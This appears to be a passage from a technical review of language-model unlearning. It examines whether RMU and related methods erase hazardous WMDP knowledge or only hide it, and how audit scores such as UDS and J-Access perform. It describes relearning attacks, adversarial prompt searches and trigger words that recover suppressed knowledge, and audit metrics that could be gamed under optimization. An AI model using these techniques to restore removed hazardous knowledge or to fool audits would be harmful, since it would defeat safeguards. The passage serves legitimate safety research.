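Li and colleagues recognized that question accuracy couldn't show whether the knowledge was gone, so they trained a linear probe at each layer of the unlearned model to predict the correct letter, A to D. They used half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took to suggest that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

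These probes were trained on the unlearned model's own hidden states, so a rotation of the representation could not have made them fail. But the loss nearly guarantees that they fail. If training drove the forget term to zero, every token of a hazardous question would have the same hidden state at layer 7, and no later layer could distinguish one such question from another. A probe at layer 7 or later would then fail regardless of what the weights still stored.

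Zephyr also seems to produce its answers well after that point. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied the logit lens to the original model and could read correct answers at layer 19. The lens can miss earlier traces, so layer 19 is only a rough estimate. RMU garbles the question before it reaches those later layers and leaves their weights unchanged, so the probe result is good evidence that the model no longer retrieves the answer when asked, but weak evidence that it no longer stores it.

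Using the answer letter as the probe's label narrows the test further. To encode the letter C, a model has to recall the fact, compare it with four options and identify the match. Disrupting any of these steps reduces the probe's accuracy to chance, even if the fact is still in the hidden state.

Li and colleagues wrote that their own method perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. In an appendix, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its accuracy on cybersecurity questions recovered. That test can't distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, because the forget set could have taught the material again. Two studies later in 2024 were designed to rule out that possibility.

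### What fine-tuning brought back

Łucki and colleagues took the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released and briefly fine-tuned it on a handful of forget-set texts, far too few to teach it the answers to the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. For comparison, they trained two more versions of Zephyr. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to the original model. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training, to make the model prefer refusals. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions.

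| Model | Ordinary questions | Logit lens, best layer | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 64.4% | 66.2% | not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The three treated models look alike on ordinary questions. By the logit lens, RMU looks cleanest, followed by NPO and then refusal training. But RMU recovered the most after fine-tuning, so selecting a model by its logit-lens reading would have meant choosing the one whose unlearning was easiest to undo. Some of NPO's greater resistance may simply be damage to the model, since its MMLU accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU.

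Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten retain-set texts, which by construction were unrelated to the hazardous topics, brought its accuracy back to 61.6%. In another test, Łucki and colleagues altered only the activations while the model ran, and accuracy rose to 64.7%, the level of the original model. Because the weights did not change, the model cannot have relearned anything, so the knowledge must still have been in them after RMU.

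*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the fact is zero, meaning that neither reveals anything about the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the same developer had trained the same model and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights in the two cases should differ only by training noise.

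Nobody can measure that directly in a large model, so they approximate it with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all of the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The model can't learn the test facts from the retraining facts, so any it recovers were hidden. As a control, they applied the same retraining to a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. This control partly substitutes for a gold model, which nobody has for WMDP.

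For facts from pretraining, RMU and two other methods all recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio is not adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, guessing alone would count as 42% recovery, and 88% recovery would mean that about 79% of the knowledge above chance had returned. Deeb and Roger got a similar result on the released RMU model. Protecting the retain set less did not make removal much more effective. On historical dates, they increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the supposedly forgotten dates. Even a good result on this test wouldn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then not expose the rest.

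The finding has held up on a newer model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered accuracy on a filtered set of cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on the separate facts raised it to 54.6%. They trace this to geometry. Hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest, and unlearning mostly changes the few high-variance ones. In their analysis, the share of a change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ² is roughly

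1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

where T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. If k·σ²·T is 3 along a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change there. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the hidden state before computing RMU's loss. This barely helped on its own, and accuracy after retraining was 53.9%. Combining it with an existing technique that filters the same kind of directions out of the gradients lowered that accuracy to 43.3% and left general knowledge almost intact. It is less clear whether the knowledge was removed or would only take longer to recover. The formula gives complete recovery along every direction if T is large enough, much as a large enough step recovered the fact from the shrunken hidden state in the earlier relearning example. However, Xiao and colleagues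 argue separately that more steps would not bring the knowledge back because the training signal along minor directions averages out, a claim that a much longer relearning run would test.

### When the probe writes sentences

For two years, the linear-probe result counted as evidence in RMU's favor. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replaced the probe that picks a letter with one that generates free text from a layer's hidden states, and had a language model grade how much hazardous content the text revealed. They compared RMU with three other methods on Zephyr, including NPO and its simplified variant SimNPO.

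RMU looks like the best of these methods on multiple choice. It scores 31.2% on the biology questions, where lower is better, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Under the free-text probe, however, RMU leaks substantially more than the other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that disturbing the ranking of a few candidate tokens at a single position is enough to make a model fail a multiple-choice question. The model's hidden state can still contain enough information to write out the answer.

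This finding is tentative. The linear-probe results in the contrast come from Li and colleagues' original measurements, which Reisizadeh and colleagues did not repeat under their own conditions. Reisizadeh and colleagues also had no gold model for WMDP, so it's unclear how much of the leakage could come from a probe learning from its training questions what biology answers usually look like. That problem affects every method in the comparison, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking. The ranking also agrees with the results of Łucki and colleagues, whose RMU model recovered more than their NPO model under a completely different test.

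Researchers still compare new methods with RMU on the measure where RMU does best. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP and counts a lower score than RMU's as an improvement.

### Why one method gives different results

RMU's loss has several adjustable settings, so studies that use different settings are in effect testing different interventions. *Measure, Don't Optimize* used a causal score to sort RMU models into deeply and shallowly unlearned groups, then retrained them on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. The deeply unlearned models recovered none of the held-out facts, while the shallowly unlearned ones recovered 69.5%.

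The length c has to suit the layer ℓ. Hidden states tend to lengthen with depth, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024) reports that the forget loss fails to converge when they are longer than c, which makes RMU less effective at middle and late layers. If a state has length 50 and the target has length 6.5, minimizing the loss means shrinking the state, but RMU is supposed to work by stretching it. Li and colleagues used a c of 6.5 at layer 7 of Zephyr and 300 at layer 15 of the larger Yi-34B. A developer who moves the loss to another layer and keeps the old c may get a model whose activations have barely changed.

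The weight α and the length of training also matter. A small α lets the forget term change the network more thoroughly, but the model may lose other abilities. *Measure, Don't Optimize* gives no general-ability score for its deep and shallow RMU models, although it gives one for comparable models made with another method. The zero revival could therefore reflect real removal, or partly reflect networks too damaged to relearn much.

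The studies also differ in how the models learned the facts to be removed. The models in *Measure, Don't Optimize* learned about invented authors in a separate round of fine-tuning, whereas WMDP covers facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods removed fine-tuned facts much better than pretrained ones, with recovery under 35%, but recovery stayed high for RMU, the third method. Fine-tuned facts may therefore be easier to remove in general, but that can't explain why RMU models had such different results on the same benchmark.

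Zou and colleagues proposed a related method, circuit breakers, in 2024. It also trains on hidden states, but it pushes the states on harmful text to be orthogonal to the original ones instead of toward a random point, in order to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. The first evaluation reported strong resistance to attacks that were not used in training, and soon afterwards Łucki and colleagues thought the method more promising than RMU's random noise. It proved considerably weaker in later tests designed with knowledge of the defense, so researchers came to see it as a defense that makes attacks harder. The earlier two-dimensional example also gives some reason for caution, since the fact in it survived a 90-degree rotation in full.

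### Blocking access or erasing knowledge

A defender of RMU can reply that it was never meant to prevent recovery by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues intended it for companies that serve a model through an interface and keep the weights private, so users see only the outputs. If such a company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can run the unlearning again before deploying the result. Deeb and Roger partly agree, noting that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. They recommend that every unlearning paper state whether it aims to remove information or only to make it hard to reach.

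*The WMDP Benchmark* isn't consistent about whether RMU erases hazardous knowledge or only blocks access to it. It describes RMU as removing the knowledge and suggests that developers could use unlearning to remove it from open models before release, though it concedes that users of those models could relearn it. Linear probes are also a strange choice of evidence if the method is only meant to block access, because users of a served model can't see its hidden states. The case that RMU erases knowledge is poor. RMU leaves nearly all of the network's weights unchanged, accuracy returns after training on unrelated text or with no training at all, and a more flexible probe recovers what the linear one missed.

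Tests limited to what a user can do are the relevant ones for judging whether RMU blocks access, and their results are more mixed. Multiple-choice accuracy near chance counts in RMU's favor. So does an automated search for adversarial prompts, which got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But that test covered one prompt from each field, and the search follows gradients. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* finds that RMU makes it harder for an attacker to work out which prompt changes would help, and Łucki and colleagues warn that noise in the hidden states can make the standard search look weaker than it is. This is similar to the obfuscated gradients of the image defenses. When Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, changes to the prompt alone raised biology accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. They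 needed the weights to find those prompts, which users of a served model don't have, and the free-form answers were often wrong and overconfident.

RMU can also fail in ordinary use, without an attack. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled many answers per question from a small RMU model trained to forget invented authors, and scored what leaked within 64 of them. The model scored 96.7, up from 84.3 before unlearning, even though RMU had lowered the score for single answers. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that adding one harmless-looking word from the forget set to an innocent question can be enough to make RMU-type models misbehave. This happens because the loss trains the model to respond to certain text by scrambling whatever comes with it. A gold model would lack the hazardous facts but still answer the innocent question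 normally.

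## A causal score for unlearning and its use in choosing models

RMU scored well on linear probes and the logit lens, which only read hidden states. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) instead used activation patching to build a causal score, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for erased knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* used UDS to sort its RMU models. Lee and colleagues also propose using UDS to choose models, which makes it an optimization target.

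### Two rounds of patching

UDS compares the unlearned model with the gold model and with the full model, which is the original before unlearning. Lee and colleagues mostly used a small Llama model with 16 layers and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Their forget set was 400 questions, a tenth of the benchmark.

In each answer they mark the words that carry the fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea" in a sentence about where an author was born. They run the full model on the question and correct answer and record the log-probability of each marked token. In stage 1, they run the gold model on the same text, copy its hidden states at one layer into the full model at the positions where it predicts the marked tokens, and let the full model finish its computation. The log-probability usually falls, because the gold model's states lack the fact. D₁(l) is the average fall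 at layer l. Stage 2 repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states to get D₂(l). D₂ should be about as large as D₁ if unlearning erased the fact, and near zero if the fact is intact.

Layer erasure ratio: r(l) = D₂(l) / D₁(l), with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1

UDS for one fact = Σ D₁(l)·r(l) / Σ D₁(l)

The sums cover only the layers where D₁ is above 0.05, which is about 11 of the 16 on average. Six of the 400 questions have no such layer and are excluded. The model's score is the average over the remaining 394.

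Here is an invented example with four layers.

| Layer | D₁ (gold states) | D₂ (unlearned states) | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | left out |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1 (1.3 before the cap) |

The score is (0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 1) / 4.0 = 0.825. An unweighted average of the three ratios would be 0.67. The score is higher because the gold model's states did little damage at layer B, so that layer's ratio gets little weight.

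Stage 1 is needed because the full model contains the fact. A patch replaces the states at only a few positions, so the layers above it can still use the rest of the question to retrieve the fact. A small fall at an early layer may therefore mean only that the full model retrieved the fact again, and stage 1 measures how large the fall would be with a source that never learned it. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by patching in the other direction, from a full model into a gold model, which can't supply the fact itself. The gold model alone predicted 61% of the answer tokens in the forget set, and with a hidden state from the full model it predicted all of them. The depth at which this began to work varied widely between tokens, which is a good reason to patch at every layer, as UDS does.

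Lee and colleagues also scored models that had trained on part of the forget set. A model trained without a tenth of it scored 0.153, and one trained without half scored 0.496. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were somewhat lower, at 0.101 and 0.455. The gold model scores 1 by construction, so the score is roughly proportional to the share of the forget set left out of training.

### A fact that the logit lens missed

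One example shows how much a causal score and a fixed reader can differ. Lee and colleagues examined the fact that an author writes "historical fiction" in a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. They computed a logit-lens score with the same weighting as UDS, decoding each hidden state through the full model's unembedding. The table gives the share of the fact erased at every second layer, according to each method.

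| Layer (numbered from 0) | Logit lens | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 11% |
| 11 | 100% | 11% |
| 13 | 100% | 23% |
| 15 (last) | 25% | 25% |
| Score over all layers | 0.801 | 0.209 |

At layer 13, the logit lens measures only how far the hidden state points toward the output vectors for "historical fiction". Unlearning had moved the state away from those vectors, leaving it further from them than the gold model's state. But the full model's two remaining layers also use many other directions in the state, and they still recovered most of the answer. With the unlearned model's states, the marked tokens kept about 74% of their usual probability, compared with 27% for the gold model's states. At the last layer, the hidden state goes straight to the unembedding, so the two methods do the same calculation.

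UDS succeeded here because the full model's later layers could handle this particular shift. But those layers are themselves a fixed reader. If an auditor copies the 90-degree rotated state from the earlier two-dimensional example into the original model, the output is 0, as it would be for a gold model. UDS would therefore be 1, even though the rotated model still answers questions about the fact perfectly.

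The same thing should happen in a transformer if someone rotates the whole residual stream and all the matrices attached to it, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did. An ordinary question would reveal that the model still has the knowledge, since it would still answer. A rotated model with a refusal trained into its last layers would pass both tests. Ordinary unlearning probably doesn't produce such a clean case, but the construction shows that a model can have a high UDS with its knowledge intact.

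### How UDS compared with 19 other metrics

Lee and colleagues tested UDS with two criteria from *OpenUnlearning*. One of them, faithfulness, is how well a metric separates models that have the target knowledge from models that don't. The benchmark has 30 of each. Some of the models with the knowledge learned it from paraphrases or biographies, and some of those without it were trained on wrong answers or the lives of real celebrities. The faithfulness score is the probability that the metric indicates more knowledge in a randomly chosen model from the first group than in one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

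Robustness is how well a reading holds up after the researcher rounds the weights to 4 bits, or fine-tunes the model on the forget set for one pass. If m is the knowledge reading before rounding and m′ the reading after it, the original score was

Q = min(m/m′, 1)

This lowers the score only if knowledge seems to come back. For relearning, *OpenUnlearning* divided the gold model's change by the unlearned model's change, again with a maximum of 1, because a model that had truly forgotten should learn no faster than one that never knew. Lee and colleagues objected that rounding can also damage a model's ability to write, which lowers some readings for reasons unrelated to knowledge. They replaced both formulas with symmetric ones:

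Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

R = 1 − |Δunl − Δgold| / (|Δunl| + |Δgold|)

where Δ is the change in the reading after relearning. If a reading falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after rounding, the old Q is 1 and the new one 0.67. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the old Q is 0.5 and the new one is again 0.67. The revision is therefore stricter about spurious falls but more lenient about returning knowledge, which is the failure that matters more for safety.

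The robustness score is the harmonic mean of Q and R, so it is low if either is low. Lee and colleagues started with 150 models made with eight methods. They averaged over those that kept at least 80% of their general ability and counted as unlearned under the metric itself. The table shows six of the 20 metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 |
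| Extraction strength (how little of the answer the model needs in order to complete it) | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| Truth ratio (probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one) | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| Fisher information (sensitivity of the weights to the forget set) | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| CKA (similarity to the gold model's hidden states) | 0.648 | 0.026 |

UDS came first on both criteria. The ranking of the other metrics depends considerably on the set-up. The truth ratio's robustness was 0.59 in *OpenUnlearning*, which used the old formulas and a larger pool of models. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the two criteria to models that handle both images and text, and the best of its thirteen metrics was BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases.

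The 60 models in the faithfulness test had either learned the facts or never seen them, and none had gone through unlearning. The test therefore can't show whether a metric recognizes hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that a UDS of 0.77 best separates the two groups, and they suggest it as the cutoff for calling a model erased. But an unlearned model may score 0.77 for reasons that don't arise in either group.

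Scores for individual facts can also vary widely around an average of 0.77. A model that had fully erased 77% of the facts and left the rest untouched would get the same average. Real models are sometimes this uneven. One that Lee and colleagues trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind.

### Similarity to the gold model

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the lowest-scoring metric in the comparison, measures whether two models arrange the same examples in the same way. If X holds one model's hidden states, with one row per example and the average subtracted, XXᵀ is a table of dot products between all pairs of examples. CKA compares this table with the other model's:

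CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖·‖YYᵀ‖)

CKA is 1 if the tables of dot products match up to scale. Rotating the hidden states changes no dot product, so the rotation that defeats UDS does not change CKA. *POUR* (2025), an unlearning paper, gives this invariance to rotation as one reason for using CKA.

Lee and colleagues turned CKA into an erasure score by measuring how much of the gap in similarity to the gold model unlearning closed. If the full model has a CKA of 0.90 with the gold model and the unlearned model has 0.95, the score is 0.5. But CKA compares how the models arrange examples, and unlearning can change that arrangement without removing a particular fact. Brief fine-tuning also shifts the whole arrangement, so CKA scored 0.013 on relearning, compared with 0.997 on rounding.

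CKA can also be misleadingly high. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that with few samples and many dimensions, unrelated random representations look similar because each example's dot product with itself dominates both tables. Cosma and Finke (2026) point out in *RULER* that CKA summarizes a whole dataset and doesn't break down naturally into scores for single records, which an individual deletion request would need.

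Rotating a representation doesn't change its CKA, but researchers have deliberately manipulated CKA in other ways. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers moved the representation of a single example and drove the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero. They also gave several layers CKA values chosen in advance while barely changing the model's behavior.

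### Choosing settings by the score

Benchmarks rank unlearning methods by combining scores for memorization, privacy and general utility. The privacy score usually comes from membership inference, which tests whether a model's outputs reveal that it trained on a given text. Lee and colleagues propose redefining the privacy score as the harmonic mean of the membership score and UDS. They first recomputed the ranking with the settings chosen under the old formula. NPO, with a UDS of 0.619, fell from second place to third, and SimNPO, with 0.739, took second.

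They then also used the new formula to choose the settings. The 18 NPO models combined three learning rates, three retention weights and two training lengths. The chosen learning rate was 0.00002 under the old formula and 0.00005 under the new one. NPO's UDS rose by 0.199 to about 0.818, crossing the 0.77 threshold. For another method, AltPO, switching formulas doubled the chosen training length, and UDS rose by only 0.016.

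UDS influenced which weights the developer would release, even though no gradient passed through it and NPO's loss stayed the same. This is selection pressure, and it can mislead in two ways. The first is by favoring models whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the true erasure of the 18 models varies around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and UDS adds an independent error of 0.05. The top-scoring model will then score about 0.85 on average, while its true erasure will be about 0.81. That gap is small, and averaging over nearly 400 questions should keep chance errors small in practice.

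A systematic error is a bigger problem because averaging doesn't remove it. A higher learning rate moves the weights further, which may erase more knowledge but may also push hidden states further from anything the full model can decode. UDS rises in both cases. Lee and colleagues conclude from the new settings that UDS steers developers toward deeper erasure, but they measure erasure with the same score that chose the settings. Retraining both NPO models on some of the facts and testing them on the rest would independently test whether the erasure is deeper.

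Selection on a different score has already gone wrong in *OpenUnlearning*, which tuned each method on memorization and utility alone because the privacy scores require a gold model that a developer wouldn't normally have. For GradDiff, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, this tuning picked a model with a forgetting score of 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the gold model. GradDiff ranked first of eight methods on memorization and utility, but last once privacy was included. Its privacy score was 0.003 because its outputs were very different from the gold model's. Lee and colleagues chose GradDiff settings from a somewhat different set of candidates, using a formula that included membership inference, and the chosen model's membership score was 0.789.

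This supports combining UDS with other measures, as Lee and colleagues do. Among the eight models they ranked, a model made with UNDIAL had the highest UDS (0.871) but a membership score of only 0.091. A developer who selected on UDS alone would have picked it, but the combined formula ranked it seventh.

There is also some direct evidence that choosing models by UDS can work. *Measure, Don't Optimize* picked GradDiff models by their UDS and then ran a relearning test. Models with an average UDS of 0.97 recovered 2.5% of the held-out facts, and those with an average of 0.34 recovered 80%. The high-UDS group also had better general ability, so damage to the models is unlikely to explain its low recovery. Selecting once among ordinary models therefore seems fairly safe when their scores are at the far ends of the scale. The evidence is weaker for models close to 0.77, or for a field that spends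 several years developing methods to raise UDS. *OpenUnlearning* leaves open whether the metrics used for tuning must be separate from those on the leaderboard.

### Stable under stress, untested under optimization

Lee and colleagues also suggest that a high UDS can replace some stress tests, because UDS hardly changes when they round or retrain a model. A developer could measure it once and skip the repeated tests, which would save a lot of computing. But this assumes that a stable score means a stable model, and a score can be wrong both before and after a change. The rotated transformer would have a UDS of 1 before rounding and very probably after it, so it would be rated fully robust. *OpenUnlearning* similarly notes that a metric that always gives the same value is perfectly robust but useless.

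Robustness to rounding and relearning also differs from robustness to optimization. Rounding changes the weights by a rule unrelated to UDS. Relearning pushes the model back toward the forgotten answers, which should lower UDS if it changes the score at all. Neither involves a search for hidden states that the full model decodes incorrectly, whereas a developer who trains or selects for UDS keeps whatever raises it, including such states. All 150 models came from methods whose losses don't contain UDS, so their stability is evidence about models that were not optimized to score well. The evidence for Metzen's image detector had the same gap until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against it. Skipping the relearning test for high scorers would also remove the main independent check on the very models that were selected for their scores.

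The cap at 1 makes the problem harder to see. If the unlearned model's states lower the answer's log-probability three times as much as the gold model's do, the erasure ratio is still 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the cap makes over-unlearning indistinguishable from success, and advise watching general ability alongside UDS. That would catch widespread damage, but some methods, such as RMU, scramble hidden states on the forget set and leave everything else almost unchanged.

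Cosma and Finke's scores can flag this kind of overshoot. One of them measures how similar each forgotten record is to its closest retained record inside the unlearned model, then ranks that similarity against the same measurement for retained records. A rank of 0.5 means that the forgotten record looks like a typical retained one, a higher rank suggests leftover memorization, and a lower rank means that unlearning pushed the record too far away. The score uses only angles within one model, so a rotation doesn't affect it. However, Cosma and Finke developed it mainly on small networks for tabular data, and it misses any memorization that doesn't show up in the model's geometry.

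Developers without a gold model can't run stage 1. Lee and colleagues suggest that they average the stage 2 falls alone, and call this a sound basis for choosing settings. On their 150 models, the average gave almost the same ranking as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). But it has no upper limit, so the model with the most distorted hidden states can get the highest score. This makes it more dangerous than the capped version under selection pressure, even though the two agree on models that weren't selected using either score.

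Lee and colleagues did not train a model against UDS, but it would be simple to try because the whole calculation is differentiable below the cap. A developer could freeze the full model, patch in the unlearned model's hidden states, and adjust the unlearned model's weights until the answer's probability falls. *Measure, Don't Optimize* lists UDS among the audits that nobody had tested under direct optimization. Its training experiment targeted a different score and used UDS only as a check. UDS stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 while the share of facts that came back after relearning rose from 28% to 39%.

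## J-Access, an audit score that was tested as a training objective

In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (August 2026), Song and colleagues used their own score, J-Access, to audit 398 unlearned models and predict how much each would recover after relearning. The predictions were moderately good for whole models but useless for single facts. The researchers then added J-Access to a training loss, an experiment that has not yet been done with UDS. Training on the score lowered it, but more of the forgotten facts came back afterwards.

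### The Jacobian lens

J-Access relies on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2026. The logit lens skips the layers that come after a hidden state, whereas the Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by a matrix J that approximates what they do:

JacobianLens(h) = LayerNorm[J·h]·W

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same token or a later one. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving how much one coordinate of h_final(t′) changes per small change in one coordinate of h(t). J is the average of these tables over many prompts and positions.

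Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h = (1, 3), and the unembedding scores "Seoul" by the first coordinate and "Lima" by the second. The logit lens ranks Lima first, by 3 to 1. But if the remaining layers, on average, swap the two coordinates, doubling the original second and halving the original first, then J·h = (6, 0.5), and the Jacobian lens ranks Seoul first.

The later tokens matter because a model often retrieves a fact well before outputting it. After an author's surname, for example, the most likely next word may be "was", while the hidden state already contains the author's birthplace for use later. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons, a version of the lens limited to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens. They averaged over 1,000 prompts, but ten gave almost the same quality, so making the lens takes little compute.

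An average can be a poor description of what the layers do in any one sentence. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens gives no reading for a direction that matters every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

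‖J·v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is how consistent it is across contexts. With a = 2, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.8, the response is 1.44. If ρ_c drops to 0.1, the response falls to 0.18, although the average size of the effect is the same. A document's topic tends to have a steady effect, but a fact that affects the output only when somebody asks one particular question might not, and the lens would then give it little weight.

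Barez and colleagues also note that the lens works best within a certain range of layers and reads mainly single tokens. It therefore has no single entry for a name like Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an answer in the TOFU benchmark, so an evaluator has to look for pieces of the name.

### Turning the lens into a score

J-Access measures how often the lens still finds a forgotten answer. For each fact, Song and colleagues choose concept tokens, the words or word pieces that stand for it. They test only questions that the unlearned model no longer answers, since a model that still gives an answer must have the words in its late hidden states. A fact counts as accessible if one of its concept tokens ranks among the top k in the vocabulary somewhere in the range of layers where the lens works.

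A(M) = accessible facts / facts tested

A model that never learned the facts also gets some hits, because the question itself makes certain words likely. The score therefore places each model on a scale between the gold model and the original:

J-Access(M) = (A(M) − A(gold)) / (A(original) − A(gold))

The gold model scores 0 and the original scores 1. In an invented example, the concept tokens reach the top k for 60% of the facts in the original model, 10% in the gold model and 44.5% in an unlearned model. The unlearned model's J-Access is (44.5 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.69, so unlearning has closed 31% of the gap between the original and gold models.

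An evaluator can compute J once from the original model or recompute it for each unlearned model, and the choice affects which kinds of hiding the score can detect. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the output is v·h, so the Jacobian of the output is v and a recomputed lens reads the model's output exactly. When the hidden state and the later weights rotate together, this lens still detects the fact, which a fixed reader and UDS both miss. When only the hidden state rotates, the model stops answering and the recomputed lens reads 0, even though a single gradient step would restore the fact. The real lens averages over many tokens and contexts, so it matches the output less closely, but J-Access still measures how well a fact connects to the output and can miss one that is stored but disconnected.

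Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a quantitative version of Yong and colleagues' point that outputs may not reveal everything a hidden state contains. If moving the state along some direction changes every token's score by the same amount, to within ε, then under their assumptions the output carries at most ε² times the variance of the signal along that direction. The Jacobian lens only adds J before the unembedding, so similar reasoning applies to any direction that J maps to zero.

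### The audit of 398 models

The models cover eight unlearning methods and came from *OpenUnlearning*, whose developers have released more than 450 checkpoints. Song and colleagues found that 85% of the models had more access to the forgotten facts than the gold model did. The median J-Access was 0.69, the same as in the example above.

The 85% is less bad than it sounds, because measurement noise alone would put about half of all perfectly unlearned models above the gold level. The median is better evidence, because noise can't easily explain why a typical model has closed less than a third of the gap. But the median covers models made with many different settings, including some that no developer would choose for release.

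Song and colleagues also checked that the score responds to the right thing. The signal was stronger than for matched decoy words, and it was absent for "twin" authors who were not in the training data. Refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference, so large rotations of the hidden states are probably uncommon in this pool. Models with high J-Access tended to have low UDS (rank correlation −0.72). Both scores are computed by decoding hidden states through layers that still work, so they could share some errors, but their decoding methods are quite different.

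Models with similar behavioral scores had widely different J-Access, even when the same method had produced them. If a paper tests only one checkpoint per method, its results may therefore reflect the chosen settings more than the method.

### Forecasting what comes back

To see whether J-Access predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They call the recovery of held-out facts "revival". The table gives rank correlations between revival and J-Access measured before fine-tuning.

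| What J-Access forecasts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Revival, all models | +0.35 |
| Revival, adjusted for behavioral forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Revival, within each method, then pooled | +0.45 |
| Revival, within each method, with a longer list of concept tokens | +0.71 |
| Fine-tuning steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Revival, only models that pass a behavioral test | +0.18 |

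If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of +0.35 means that in about 62% of randomly chosen pairs, the model with the higher J-Access will also have more revival. The model with the higher J-Access will recover in fewer steps in about 75% of pairs. Among models that pass the behavioral test, the figure is 56%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The last row matters most in practice, because a model that fails an ordinary test can be rejected without an internal audit. Song and colleagues counted a model as passing if its Forget Quality was above 0.01. Forget Quality is the p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model's answers with the gold model's, so passing means the test found no clear difference between them. Part of the drop may be statistical, because models that pass probably differ less in J-Access than the whole pool does, and a narrower range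 lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. An auditor would still have to judge models within that narrower range.

J-Access forecasts better within a method than across methods, and the correlation was positive in all eight methods. The increase from +0.45 to +0.71 with a longer word list is encouraging but also a little worrying, because an auditor with a new forget set has to choose the words before knowing which ones will work.

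Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, forecast relearning from the weights instead. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

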